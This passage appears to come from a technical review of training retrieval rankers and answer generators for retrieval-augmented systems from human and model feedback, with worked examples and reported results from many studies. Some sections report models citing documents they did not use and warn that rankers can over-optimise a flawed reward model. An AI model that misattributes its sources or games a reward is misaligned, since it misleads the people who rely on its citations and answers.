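However, the shares of credit can be wrong. When Nematov and colleagues tested pairs of near-duplicate documents, the one that came first got more credit, and reversing the order swapped their credit. They also tested questions that needed two documents in sequence. For example, one document named the most popular actor on an imaginary planet, and another gave that actor's salary. Every method gave too little credit to the document that identified the most popular actor, probably because the salary document also named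 the actor, so the generator could reproduce most of the answer from it alone.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) presents a method for paying publishers whose pages contribute to AI answers. It assumes that the value of a set of documents is a sum of maxima, so it does not have to test every combination. It matched the accuracy of earlier methods with as little as one-ninth of the resources. The assumption seems better suited to payments than to training a ranker. Adding a document can never lower a maximum, so this kind of calculation cannot show that B made the answer worse.

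### Asking a model which documents it used

Asking the generator which documents it used takes even less work. Many generators already cite their sources, and Allan and colleagues suggested using these citations to trace feedback on an answer back to documents. If the answer about leave cites document B and gets a thumbs-down, B gets a negative label. This works only if the citations identify the documents that shaped the answer.

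An early test gave reason to doubt that a model's citations show where its answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built to answer from documents. They pasted each phrase into another document, where it had no useful context, and asked the question again. When that document was one the model had considered relevant but never cited, the model now cited it 57% of the time. When the document was random, the model cited it 12% of the time. At least some of the time, the model seemed to choose citations by matching words between the answer and the documents.

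Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They changed a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, to a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original date must have remembered it. Across six small models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. Within one family of models, the larger ones generally answered from memory more often. The share also depended on how far the false date was from the original.

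Citations did not show which answers came from the model's memory. Among the four models that cited reliably, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim distinguished the two no better than chance. Removing passages one at a time worked only slightly better, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A help desk may get fewer answers from memory, because a model is much less likely to have memorised one company's leave allowance than a fact from Wikipedia.

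### Model judges at Baidu

A language model can also label the documents after the answer is finished. Zhong and colleagues describe how Baidu does this in its search engine, using models in place of users throughout. In one step, a model judges whether the answer meets the need behind the question, whether its factual claims agree with fresh search results and, for broad questions, whether it covers enough perspectives. If the answer fails, the system searches for what is missing and tries again, up to a limit.

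Once an answer passes, a model gives each of its source documents a label from 0 (no contribution) to 4 (critical contribution). The label depends on whether parts of the answer trace back to the document and whether the document supplied anything that the others did not. The system repeats the judgement with the documents in several random orders and resolves conflicting labels through further comparison or aggregation.

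For an accepted answer of five days, A would probably get a 4, C a 1 and B a 0. The scale has no negative labels, so B scores no worse than a harmless page about parking. The system also labels documents only for answers that pass, so if B leads to a ten-day answer that fails, the failure can prompt another search but gives B no label. Duplicates could also lose credit, as they do under removal, because neither copy supplies anything the other lacks.

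Baidu nevertheless got better answers when it trained on this feedback instead of clicks. The share of answers that passed an automatic evaluation rose by 4.2 percentage points. When people compared answers from the old and new systems without knowing which was which, the share of comparisons the new system won exceeded the share it lost by 4.8 percentage points. That was the second-largest human-judged gain among ten upgrades that Zhong and colleagues report.

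People judged only the outcome, and the training used no reader ratings. The experiment supports using model judges instead of clicks. It doesn't show how much the 0-to-4 labels contributed, because Baidu did not compare them with a simpler method such as copying the verdict to every document.

### Giving each search its own credit

A search agent is a language model that can search several times before it answers, reading the results of each search before deciding what to look for next. A single score at the end therefore has to cover every search. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training works better when each search gets credit for what it found.

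They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 14,000 questions, using annotations that showed which passages contained each needed fact. The credit for search *t* was

credit(*t*) = max(0, *c*ₜ − highest earlier *c*)

where *c*ₜ is the share of the needed facts found by the end of that search. If a question needs three facts, and the first search finds one, the second finds nothing new and the third finds the other two, the credits are 1/3, 0 and 2/3. The model tried each question five times. Training compared the credit for each search with the credit for the same step in the other attempts, and applied the difference only to the words of that search query. The score for the final answer still applied to the whole attempt.

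F1, an automatic score from 0 to 100, measured how much the final answers overlapped with reference answers. Training on the final answer alone gave an average F1 of 51.25 over seven question sets. Adding the credit to the score for the whole attempt raised the average to 52.64, and giving the credit to the search that earned it raised the average to 54.34.

To check that the placement of the credit was responsible, they shuffled the credits among different attempts at the same question. Correctly placed credit beat shuffled credit by 2.12 points. The advantage was 3.12 points with a cruder form of credit, which only recorded whether the search results contained the final answer. Shuffling the cruder credit lowered the average to 50.39, below the result with no search credit. A system that often attributes a bad answer to the wrong document could likewise do worse than one that ignores the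 ratings, although this experiment did not test a ranker or use human ratings. A help desk would also rarely have a list of the passages needed for each question.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from better searching. On 1,200 separate questions, the share of needed facts that the model found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. When the two versions found the same share of the facts, the one with search credit did not consistently write better answers.

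## Training the ranker on ratings and on predicted ratings

Once each document has a label, training can adjust the ranker until its scores agree with the labels. A company can train on answers its readers have already rated. It can also have a program score new answers, so that training can test documents the old ranking would have hidden. Most recent research uses such programs, which usually score answers by their agreement with a reference answer. In the fullest experiment with human grades, from 2022, people graded retrieved passages rather than model-written answers.

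### Losses for a grade, a pair and a list

A loss measures how far the ranker's scores are from matching the labels. Training lowers the loss by changing the ranker's weights in many small steps.

The simplest losses treat each document alone. For a document with label *y*, the loss can be the squared error

(*s*(*q*, *d*) − *y*)²

or, when the labels are only yes (1) and no (0),

−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

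where *p* is the ranker's probability of "yes". *More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision* (2026) describes a Qwen3 ranker trained on 60,000 question-document pairs with yes and no labels. A yes meant that the question set listed the document as evidence, so these were relevance labels, not ratings.

A ranker only has to put documents in the right order, but a loss on single documents also penalizes scores that differ from their labels. If A has a label of 0.8 and B a label of 0.1, scores of 3 and 2 put them in the right order but still give a large squared error.

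A loss on pairs depends only on the difference between two scores. When the labels favor A over B, it is

log[ 1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))) ]

which is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. Suppose the help desk's old ranker scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.4. The loss is log(1 + exp(0.4)), or 0.913. Raising A's score slightly would lower the loss by 0.599 times the change, and so would lowering B's score. A training step of size 0.5 therefore moves each score by 0.5 × 0.599, or about 0.30. A rises to about 1.30, B falls to about 1.10, and the order reverses. The implied chance that A is the better document goes from 40% to 55%.

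In practice, a training step that promotes A over B may also reorder documents about parental leave, because the ranker computes every score from the same weights.

A loss on a whole list compares two sets of shares:

−Σ *t*(*d*) log [ exp *s*(*q*, *d*) / Σ exp *s*(*q*, *d*) ]

where *t*(*d*) is the share of the total weight that document *d* should get. If one document should get all of it, this is the usual retriever loss. Credits can be negative, so they need converting into shares first, for instance by taking exp(credit / 0.25) and dividing by the total. The Shapley values of 0.55, −0.20 and 0.05 for A, B and C become shares of about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. If the ranker scores C at 0.5, its own shares are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. A step of size 0.5 moves each score by half the gap between the two shares, to 1.26, 1.18 and 0.46, so A again overtakes B. The constant 0.25 is a choice, and a smaller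 one would put nearly all the weight on A.

All these losses depend on the quality of the labels. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) examines the choice of loss separately from label quality. It applies the same losses to pairs chosen with the generator's help, pairs taken from the ranker's existing order, and pairs with meaningless labels. The meaningless labels show how each loss responds to noise.

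### Correcting for what the old ranker chose

Readers can rate only answers written from documents that the old ranker selected. This distorts the training data, a problem known as exposure bias.

Suppose the help desk gives the generator one document at a time. The old ranker has some randomness built in, and for questions about leave it chooses B 90% of the time and A 10%. Readers accept 80% of the answers from A and 10% of those from B. After 1,000 ratings, A has 80 accepted answers and B has 90. A ranker that learned to favor the document with more accepted answers would keep B first.

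The standard correction divides each rating by the probability that the system would show that document:

estimate for *d* = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the answers written from *d*, *r*ᵢ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, *p*ᵢ is the probability and *n* is the number of ratings in the whole log. For A this gives 80 / 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.8, and for B it gives 90 / 0.9 / 1,000 = 0.1, which are the true acceptance rates.

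*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) developed the method for clicks on search results. People are more likely to look at the top of a results page than the bottom. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains that a click lower down should therefore count for more. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used weights that rose from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth, based on how often people clicked at each position. Search engines have to estimate what people looked at, but an answering system can record which documents it sent to the generator and how likely it was to choose them.

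The same idea can predict how a new ranker would perform before anyone uses it. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) gives the rule, which weights each rating by

probability that the new ranker makes this choice / probability that the old ranker made it

If a new ranker would choose A 90% of the time, the 80 approvals for A each count nine times and the 90 approvals for B each count as one-ninth. The weighted total is 730 out of 1,000, so the predicted approval rate is 73%, compared with 17% now.

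Weighting makes the estimate less certain. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error of the estimate for A is 0.09. If the old ranker had chosen A only 1% of the time, about ten answers would carry a weight of 100 each, and the standard error would be 0.28, too large to be useful. Selecting several documents increases the uncertainty because the weight depends on the probability of the whole selection. If a system includes each of five documents independently with probability one half, every combination has a probability of 1 in 32 and a weight of 32. Capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but reintroduces some of the bias.

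Weighting can't correct for documents that the old ranker never selects, because their probability of selection is zero, so the system has to select some documents at random. The main algorithm in *Online-Optimized RAG for Tool Use and Function Calling* (2025) does this. It draws an item with a known probability, gets feedback on whether the item was the right one, and corrects for the probability when updating the stored vectors. The paper also offers a version without exploration, so that current users don't get worse results for the benefit of later users. The feedback in the paper is about a single item, which is much easier to learn from than a thumbs-down on an answer written from five documents.

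### FeedbackQA, with grades from people

Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) report the most direct test of training a ranker on human ratings in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*. They collected questions and passages about Covid-19 from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the governments of Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. A retriever trained on this material picked the best two passages for each question. Crowdworkers, paid 40 cents a response, rated each passage "excellent", "good", "could be improved" or "bad" and wrote an explanation. The dataset, FeedbackQA, has 9,434 rated pairs of questions and passages, with three raters for each pair.

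The raters graded retrieved passages rather than generated text, so each grade applied to one document and didn't have to be split among several. The setting was also somewhat artificial, since crowdworkers had written the questions in advance from the passages. Li and colleagues describe it as a simulation of a deployed system.

A ranker was trained to predict the share of raters who would choose each grade. If two raters chose excellent and one chose bad, the target was (2/3, 0, 0, 1/3). The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which differs from the earlier penalty on predicted grade shares only by an amount that training cannot change.

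To answer a question, the system scored each of the retriever's top five passages by adding the retriever's probability that the passage was correct to the ranker's probability that a rater would call it excellent. Using the probability of "excellent" worked better than using the average grade. Under this rule, a passage with a 50% chance of excellent and a 50% chance of bad would beat one with chances of 30% for excellent, 60% for good and 10% for could be improved, despite having a much lower average grade. The rule therefore suits a system designed to put an outright answer first more than one designed to avoid bad answers.

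The table shows how often the correct passage came first, as a percentage. The control ranker learned from the original training data instead of ratings, with each correct passage labelled excellent and random passages labelled bad.

| Questions from | Retriever alone | Ranker trained on ratings | Control ranker | Ranker trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 47.25 | 55.13 | 54.29 | 55.63 |
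| US | 65.30 | 65.97 | 64.80 | 67.54 |
| Canada | 81.49 | 83.74 | 83.20 | 84.99 |
| UK | 48.50 | 51.07 | 49.63 | 53.21 |
| WHO | 81.19 | 77.05 | 77.96 | 78.51 |
| Average | 64.75 | 66.59 | 65.98 | 67.97 |

Training on the ratings raised average accuracy by 1.84 points, but the control ranker gained 1.23 points without any ratings, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Better evidence for the ratings comes from adding them to the original data (last column), which raised accuracy from 65.98 to 67.97. The resulting ranker significantly outperformed all the others. The ratings also seem to have helped more per example, since there were far fewer of them. Accuracy also rose on the Canadian questions, although nobody had rated passages for those.

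Accuracy on the WHO questions fell by more than four points. The ratings are probably not the main cause, because the control ranker also lost more than three points on these questions. The WHO set was the smallest, with about 138 test questions, so the fall amounts to about six questions. The set counts as much in the average as the US set, which was nearly twenty times larger. A company that looked only at the average would miss a loss like this in one part of its collection.

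Li and colleagues then used the same rankers with a stronger retriever, without collecting new ratings. The ranker trained on ratings raised accuracy from 67.42 to 69.12, significantly higher than the control ranker's 68.33, and the ranker trained on both kinds of data reached 70.10. This time accuracy on the WHO questions rose slightly, from 81.97 to 82.51. The ratings were therefore still useful after a change of retriever, which is encouraging for a company that expects to replace its own.

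The experiment did not correct for exposure bias. People rated only the top two passages, but the ranker reordered the top five, so it had to score many unrated passages by their resemblance to rated ones. The models are also small and old by current standards. A stronger ranker might learn more from the same ratings, or it might improve less because it already ranks passages well.

### Pistis-RAG, with simulated ratings

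Bai, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Pistis-RAG*, addressed the harder case of a single label for a whole list. Their system has three labels, for an answer that a user copies, regenerates or dislikes. In the experiments, the researchers simulated these labels instead of collecting them from users. They had a language model answer multiple-choice exam questions and treated a correct answer as copied, a wrong one as regenerated, and a reply with no answer as disliked.

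The ranker ordered worked examples for the generator to read before it answered a new question. Each example was an exam question with its answer. For training, the researchers drew random lists of five examples and had the generator answer a question after reading each list. This took about two years of processor time on A800 chips and produced 10 million labelled lists.

Random lists let the training separate each example's effect from the effects of the others, and random selection would do the same for the documents about leave. A working help desk has no data from random selection, and a few ratings a month would never approach 10 million.

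In the test, the baseline system gave the generator five examples in the order an ordinary ranker chose, and Pistis-RAG changed the order. Accuracy rose from 49.60% to 52.61% on MMLU, an English set covering 57 subjects, and from 77.87% to 83.39% on C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart. These are gains of 3.0 and 5.5 percentage points, which Bai and colleagues report as relative increases, 6.06% and 7.09%. Answers took 16% to 18% longer with Pistis-RAG.

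These results measure correctness against an answer key. Unlike a real employee, a simulated user always copies a correct answer and never copies a wrong one. The generators, Llama 2 and Qwen2, also had much more room to improve on exam questions than current models do.

### Scoring answers without a person

A ranker in training has to try far more sets of documents than readers could rate. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) samples eight sets for each question and has the generator answer ten times from each set, which makes 80 answers to judge per question.

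A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number that rates the answer. It can learn from people's choices between answers, using the same pairwise loss that trains a ranker on documents. Once trained, it can score any number of new answers.

A reward model's scores are only predictions, and a good result on one test may not carry over to another. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) lists a reward model with 27 billion parameters that scored 94.3% on RewardBench, a common test, but agreed with people's choices only 76.6% of the time on PandaLM. Answers written from documents raise their own difficulties. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a separate test, RAG-RewardBench, that covers conflicting documents, detailed citations, questions that need several documents and questions that a system should decline to answer.

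Comparing each answer with a reference is cheaper but cruder. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a retriever with a reward of 1 if the answer contains the reference and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference is "five days", the wrong answer "Ten days, up from five days last year" would get a reward of 1. *Judge as A Judge* (2025) compares the best answers to 200 questions as chosen by people, by two language model judges and by a word-matching score. The choices based on the word-matching score agreed least with the others.

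A rating of a finished answer, whether human or predicted, cannot train a ranker the way a document label can. A small change in the score the ranker gives a document doesn't affect the answer until two documents swap places, so the rating provides no gradient for training the ranker directly. Reinforcement learning gets around this by having the ranker choose documents with some randomness. Training then makes a choice more likely if it led to a better answer than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one.

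*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) covers one family of such methods and finds that their rewards are often hand-written substitutes for what users want. It cautions that these substitutes may fail on new kinds of questions and recommends rewards based on users' long-term behavior.

### RRPO step by step

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) present a clear version of this approach in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RRPO, trains the ranker and leaves the generator unchanged.

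**Selection.** A word-matching retriever fetches 100 candidates. The ranker scores each one and converts the scores into shares, as the loss on a whole list does. It then draws documents one at a time. The chance of drawing a document next, π(*d*), is its share divided by the total share of the documents still available. If A, B and C were the only candidates, with scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 0.5, A would be drawn first 32% of the time, B 48% and C 20%. If B were drawn first, the chance of drawing A next would be 62%.

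**Reward.** After each draw, the generator answers the question from the documents selected so far. The reward is the sum of three automatic scores. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 measures word overlap and is scaled here from 0 to 1. The third score is 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer and −1 if it does not.

If the reference is "five days", the answer "five days" scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The answer "ten days" scores 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. It gets 0.5 for word overlap because half its words match, even though it would mislead employees.

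**Baseline.** A reward of 3 is weak evidence that the ranker chose well if the question was so easy that any documents would have led to a good answer. Wu and colleagues therefore also have the generator answer from the same number of the old ranker's top documents, and call the resulting reward *V*. When only one document is used, the credit for choosing it is its reward minus *V*. If the new ranker draws A, with a reward of 3, and the old one would have sent B, with a reward of −0.5, the credit is 3 − (−0.5) = 3.5.

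With several documents, each draw also gets some credit for what follows. For draw *t*, the method computes

δₜ = *r*ₜ + 0.99 *V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ

and adds the later values of δ to it, with each counting about 94% as much as the one before. It then rescales the results using the average and spread of recent ones. A more common design trains a separate network to predict *V*, but the researchers found that such networks predicted these rewards poorly because the rewards jump between a few values.

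**Limits on change.** For each draw, training maximises

min[ ρ*Â*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) *Â* ] − 0.1 (1/ρ + log ρ − 1)

where *Â* is the rescaled credit, and ρ is the new ranker's probability of making this draw divided by the old ranker's. The clip function replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. If the old ranker drew A first 32% of the time, the formula stops rewarding further increases once the chance reaches about 39%. The last term is a penalty that is zero when the two rankers agree and grows as they move apart. These limits protect against a few lucky answers pulling the ranker a long way from an order that already worked.

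### What RRPO achieved

Wu and colleagues trained a ranker with about 0.3 billion parameters and used Qwen2.5-7B as the generator. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually need facts from more than one document, F1 (on a 100-point scale, here and below) rose from 41.23 to 43.22. On AmbigNQ, a set of search questions reworded to have one clear answer, it rose from 48.55 to 49.67. Both gains were statistically significant, but they were much smaller than the gains from adding the untrained ranker to the word-matching retriever, which had already improved F1 by 5.8 points on HotpotQA and 16.4 on AmbigNQ.

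The gains also depended on the ranker. On HotpotQA, the jina ranker gained 1.5 points and the bge ranker gained 0.3. A small Qwen3 ranker gained 2.0 points but still did far worse than using no ranker, with an F1 of 27.73 against 35.42.

The trained ranker also helped generators it had not been trained with. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, F1 on HotpotQA rose from 44.62 to 46.37, and the researchers report gains with Llama 3.1, GLM-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewording the generator's instructions did not remove the gain. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found that a document's utility differs between generators, but part of what makes a document useful is evidently common to many of them. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes a ranker, Rank4Gen, that instead learns each generator's preferences.

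Transfer to new kinds of questions was weaker. F1 rose by about one point on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that need several documents. On the harder MuSiQue, it rose from 16.33 to 16.35 with one document per question. Wu and colleagues point out that the word-matching retriever often failed to find the right documents for MuSiQue, which no ranker can fix.

Simpler reinforcement learning came fairly close to the full method. On AmbigNQ, treating the whole selection as one choice gave an F1 of 49.06, and training a separate network for the baseline gave 48.97. The paper doesn't compare RRPO with ordinary training on relevance labels, on the grounds that its candidates had no such labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding answers and how much from any extra training on similar questions.

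Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, although they trained a retriever rather than a ranker. They matched human relevance labels to the documents and ran the same reinforcement learning with different rewards. Average F1 over seven question sets was 40.76 before training, 40.80 after training on relevance, 40.86 after training on the F1 of the answers, and 41.10 after training on an equal mix of the two. Ordinary training on relevance labels lowered it to 39.56. The differences between the rewards are tiny and come from a single training run, so they give little reason to expect much from rewarding answers alone. The mix did best, which suggests keeping some relevance labels in the training.

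RRPO bases its reward on whether an answer matches reference answers, not on human ratings. This works for questions with a short, known answer, but it doesn't measure whether a reader would find an answer clear or complete.

### DynamicRAG and Reward-RAG

DynamicRAG, from Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicRAG*, lets the ranker decide how many documents to send as well as their order. The ranker is a language model that first learns to imitate an expert model's selections. It then produces several selections for each question, and a program scores the answer that the generator writes from each. Training uses only the best selection, τ⁺, and the worst, τ⁻, with the loss

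−log σ( β [ log(π(τ⁺) / π₀(τ⁺)) − log(π(τ⁻) / π₀(τ⁻)) ] )

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), π is the probability that the ranker now gives a selection, π₀ is the probability before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly differences count. This method is called direct preference optimisation. It is the pairwise loss again, where the score of a selection is how much more likely training has made it.

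The reward combines exact match, similarity in meaning, word overlap, a language model's assessment and a bonus of 1 / (1 + length), which favors short answers. People might not share that preference, since voters on Search Arena tended to choose longer answers. Removing this stage of training lowered average exact match over three question sets from 47.1 to 39.9. Some of that difference may come from better answer writing rather than better ranking, because the ranker and the generator shared weights by default. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) also trains the ranker and generator together, using a reward from the final answer.

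Wu and colleagues compare their exact match score of 30.03 on HotpotQA with 29.40 for DynamicRAG, and stress that their ranker is much smaller. However, the DynamicRAG score comes from a version built on Llama 2, an older model than the generator they used. DynamicRAG scored 36.7 when it was built on Llama 3. Because the generators differ, the comparison gives little evidence about which way of training a ranker is better.

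*Reward-RAG* (Nguyen, Chin and Tai, 2024) trains the retriever using a reward model that scores documents rather than answers. GPT-4o rated the relevance of documents to 9,000 questions on a scale from 0 to 2, and the reward model was trained with the squared-error loss to predict those ratings. It then scored the top 50 documents for each of about 100,000 questions. Documents that scored above a threshold became positive examples and the rest became negative examples for training the retriever with the usual retriever loss.

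People's main role in this process was to supply a few examples meant to show GPT-4o how a person would judge. Nguyen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels for 50 questions and found them 83% accurate with step-by-step instructions and 70% accurate with ten worked examples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave the same label only 61.3% of the time, so the labels depend heavily on which model judges.

Training raised the retriever's ranking score on the Natural Questions set from 41.7 to 60.0 out of 100, although the starting model had never trained on labelled questions. But with GPT-4 as the generator, Reward-RAG did worse than an existing combination of retrievers on four of five sets of medical questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 64.5% with Reward-RAG, 82.8% with the existing retrievers and 83.9% with no documents.

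### Using a reward model trained on people's ratings

None of these three methods learned from readers' ratings of answers, but RRPO could with one change. The company would score answers with a reward model trained on its readers' choices, instead of by their match with a reference answer, and keep the selection, the baseline and the limits on change.

The baseline suits such a reward model well because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, and RRPO already compares two answers to the same question, one generated from the new ranker's documents and one from the old ranker's.

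The company would no longer need reference answers, so it could train on the questions employees actually ask, including those without a short answer. The reward could also reflect qualities that word matching can't measure, such as whether the answer includes a warning that the leave rule has changed. Each rating would also be useful for more questions, because the reward model learns from ratings on all subjects and applies what it learns to questions whose answers nobody has rated.

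However, the ranker would also learn the reward model's mistakes. If readers vote for answers with more citations whether or not the citations support the claims, the ranker may learn to choose documents that are easy to cite. Training heavily on such a reward can lead to over-optimisation, where the predicted rating rises but the answers get no better.

Exposure bias also affects the reward model. It was trained on answers written with the old ranker's documents, so its predictions may be less reliable for answers written with different ones. RRPO's limits on change help by keeping the new selections close to the old ones. The method also scores an answer after each document, so the reward model would have to score answers written from one or two documents when readers had rated only answers written from five.

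DynamicRAG would require less of a reward model, which would only have to identify the best and worst of several answers. Reward-RAG would need a different kind of rating, because its reward model scores documents rather than answers. The company could ask people to grade documents directly, which amounts to collecting relevance labels again, or work out each document's share of the credit for an answer before training the reward model.

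## Using ratings to improve the written answer, compared with improving retrieval

A reward model that can train the ranker can also improve the written answer directly, either by choosing among drafts or by retraining the generator. Most studies that compare components find that training the generator raises scores more than training the ranker, but nearly all of them use automatic scores.

### Choosing among drafts

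For a question *q*, the generator writes *n* drafts, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and the system shows

the draft *a*ᵢ with the highest *r*(*q*, *a*ᵢ)

where *r* is the reward model's score. Researchers call this best-of-*n* or rejection sampling. It leaves the generator unchanged, so it works even with a model that a company rents and cannot retrain, but each question takes *n* times as much writing.

Drafts differ because the generator chooses its words with some randomness, but drafts written from the same documents tend to fail together. If each draft had an independent 30% chance of being good, four drafts would include a good one 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Suppose instead that half the questions come with the right documents, which give each draft an independent 60% chance of being good, and the other half come with the wrong documents, which never lead to a good draft. A single draft is still good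 30% of the time, but four drafts include a good one only 49% of the time, and adding more drafts can't raise that above 50%.

These figures are also upper limits, because they assume that the reward model always picks the good draft. If the help desk's ranker sends only document B, every draft will probably give the wrong answer of ten days, and the reward model can only pick the best-written draft.

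### Changing the generator's weights

Reinforcement learning can train the generator much as it trains a ranker, with whole answers in place of selections of documents. It usually maximises the average of

*r*(*q*, *a*) − β log[ π(*a*) / π₀(*a*) ]

where π(*a*) is the probability that the generator now writes answer *a*, π₀(*a*) is the probability before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original generator. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 from its reward.

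Direct preference training needs no reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one that a reader chose and one that the reader rejected, using the same loss that DynamicRAG applies to selections of documents. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.63 once the chosen answer is twice as likely as it was before training and the rejected answer is half as likely.

The generator wrote the whole answer, so neither method has to divide a rating among documents. But training can still penalize the generator for the ranker's mistake. Suppose a reader prefers an answer that says five days, written from document A, to one that says ten days, written from document B. Training on that pair with B as the input would reward the generator for giving a figure that B contradicts. Pairs are safer when both answers come from the same documents, as they do in SciArena but not in Search Arena.

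### WebGPT

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared drafting with reinforcement learning, using human judgements throughout. The researchers taught GPT-3 to search Bing, follow links and save quotations in a text-only web browser, then write an answer from what it had saved. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people. The researchers also collected about 21,500 human choices between pairs of answers, mostly to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and trained the reward model on about 16,000 of them.

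The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit comparison used the system's answers without their citations, so that the two would look more alike.

Best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons against the same model trained only on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning won 58%. These are gains of 0.75 and 0.32 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so best-of-64 helped more than twice as much. Each of the 64 attempts did its own browsing, so the reward model could choose between different evidence as well as different wording. A help desk could get some of the same benefit by writing its drafts from different selections of documents.

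Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 brought little improvement. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is because both methods exploit the same reward model, whose errors reinforcement learning can magnify, and because reinforcement learning makes the drafts less varied. They also found that the writing explained slightly more of the variation in predicted ratings than the browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. They therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotations after each browsing session, which made training about twice as efficient.

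Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to train search agents, usually with an answer key in place of the reward model. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, list results for models with 7 billion parameters on seven question sets. Training on a model's own successful attempts gave an average exact match of 34.8%, and reinforcement learning gave 43.1%. This comparison differs from WebGPT's because the first method selects answers for training rather than for the reader, and because an answer key is harder to exploit than a reward model.

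### FITS, where people said which step had failed

The most direct comparison of components using human ratings is Meta's *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022). Meta paid crowdworkers to chat with bots that searched the web, on tasks such as finding a hypoallergenic dog breed. The resulting dataset, FITS, has over 210,000 utterances from more than 14,000 conversations.

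After each of the bot's replies, the crowdworker marked it as satisfactory or not and said what would have improved it. If the search query was the problem, they wrote a better one. If the bot had missed something in the search results, they selected the relevant passage. For any other problem, they wrote a better reply. The conversation then continued with the correction in place, so that an early mistake would not spoil the rest of it.

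The bots produced about half the utterances. The crowdworkers found nothing wrong with 57% of these replies. They blamed the search query in 12% of them, the use of the results in 16% and the reply itself in 15%. More than two-thirds of the faults therefore arose after the search, when the bots used the results or wrote the reply.

The researchers trained SeeKeR, a bot with 3 billion parameters, in several ways. SeeKeR writes a search query, picks out useful text from the results and then writes its reply, so people's corrections could train each step. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings trained either a reward model that chose among drafts or a second output that a method called Director adds to the language model. This output estimates how suitable each possible next word is and steers the reply as the model writes it.

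The table gives the judgements of people who talked to each version, as percentages of replies. The published figures do not add up to 100%.

| Training | Good replies | Query at fault | Use of results at fault | Reply at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Written comments | 51.3 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Corrected replies | 52.2 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| Thumbs, choosing among drafts | 53.7 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
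| Thumbs, with Director | 55.5 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| Corrections to each step | 56.7 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Step corrections and thumbs, with Director | 59.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 11.6 |

Training mostly reduced faults in the step it targeted. Choosing among drafts reduced faults in the reply from 13.2% to 11.2% but barely changed the other two columns. Corrections to each step reduced faults most in the search query, from 11.9% to 8.6%. Combining the two kinds of feedback gave the most good replies, which suggests that each fixes some problems that the other doesn't.

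However, a correction contains much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A person who writes a better search query identifies the faulty step and also supplies the right output for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that identifying the faulty step alone would produce the same gain. It also didn't train a ranker, because an outside search engine ordered the results.

The methods ranked differently for an older bot, BlenderBot 2, which started with only 33.2% good replies. Corrected replies raised this to 40.3%, while choosing among drafts raised it to 36.1%. A weaker bot probably writes fewer good drafts to choose from. Step corrections again did better than corrected replies, at 42.0%, and adding thumbs with Director raised it to 47.0%.

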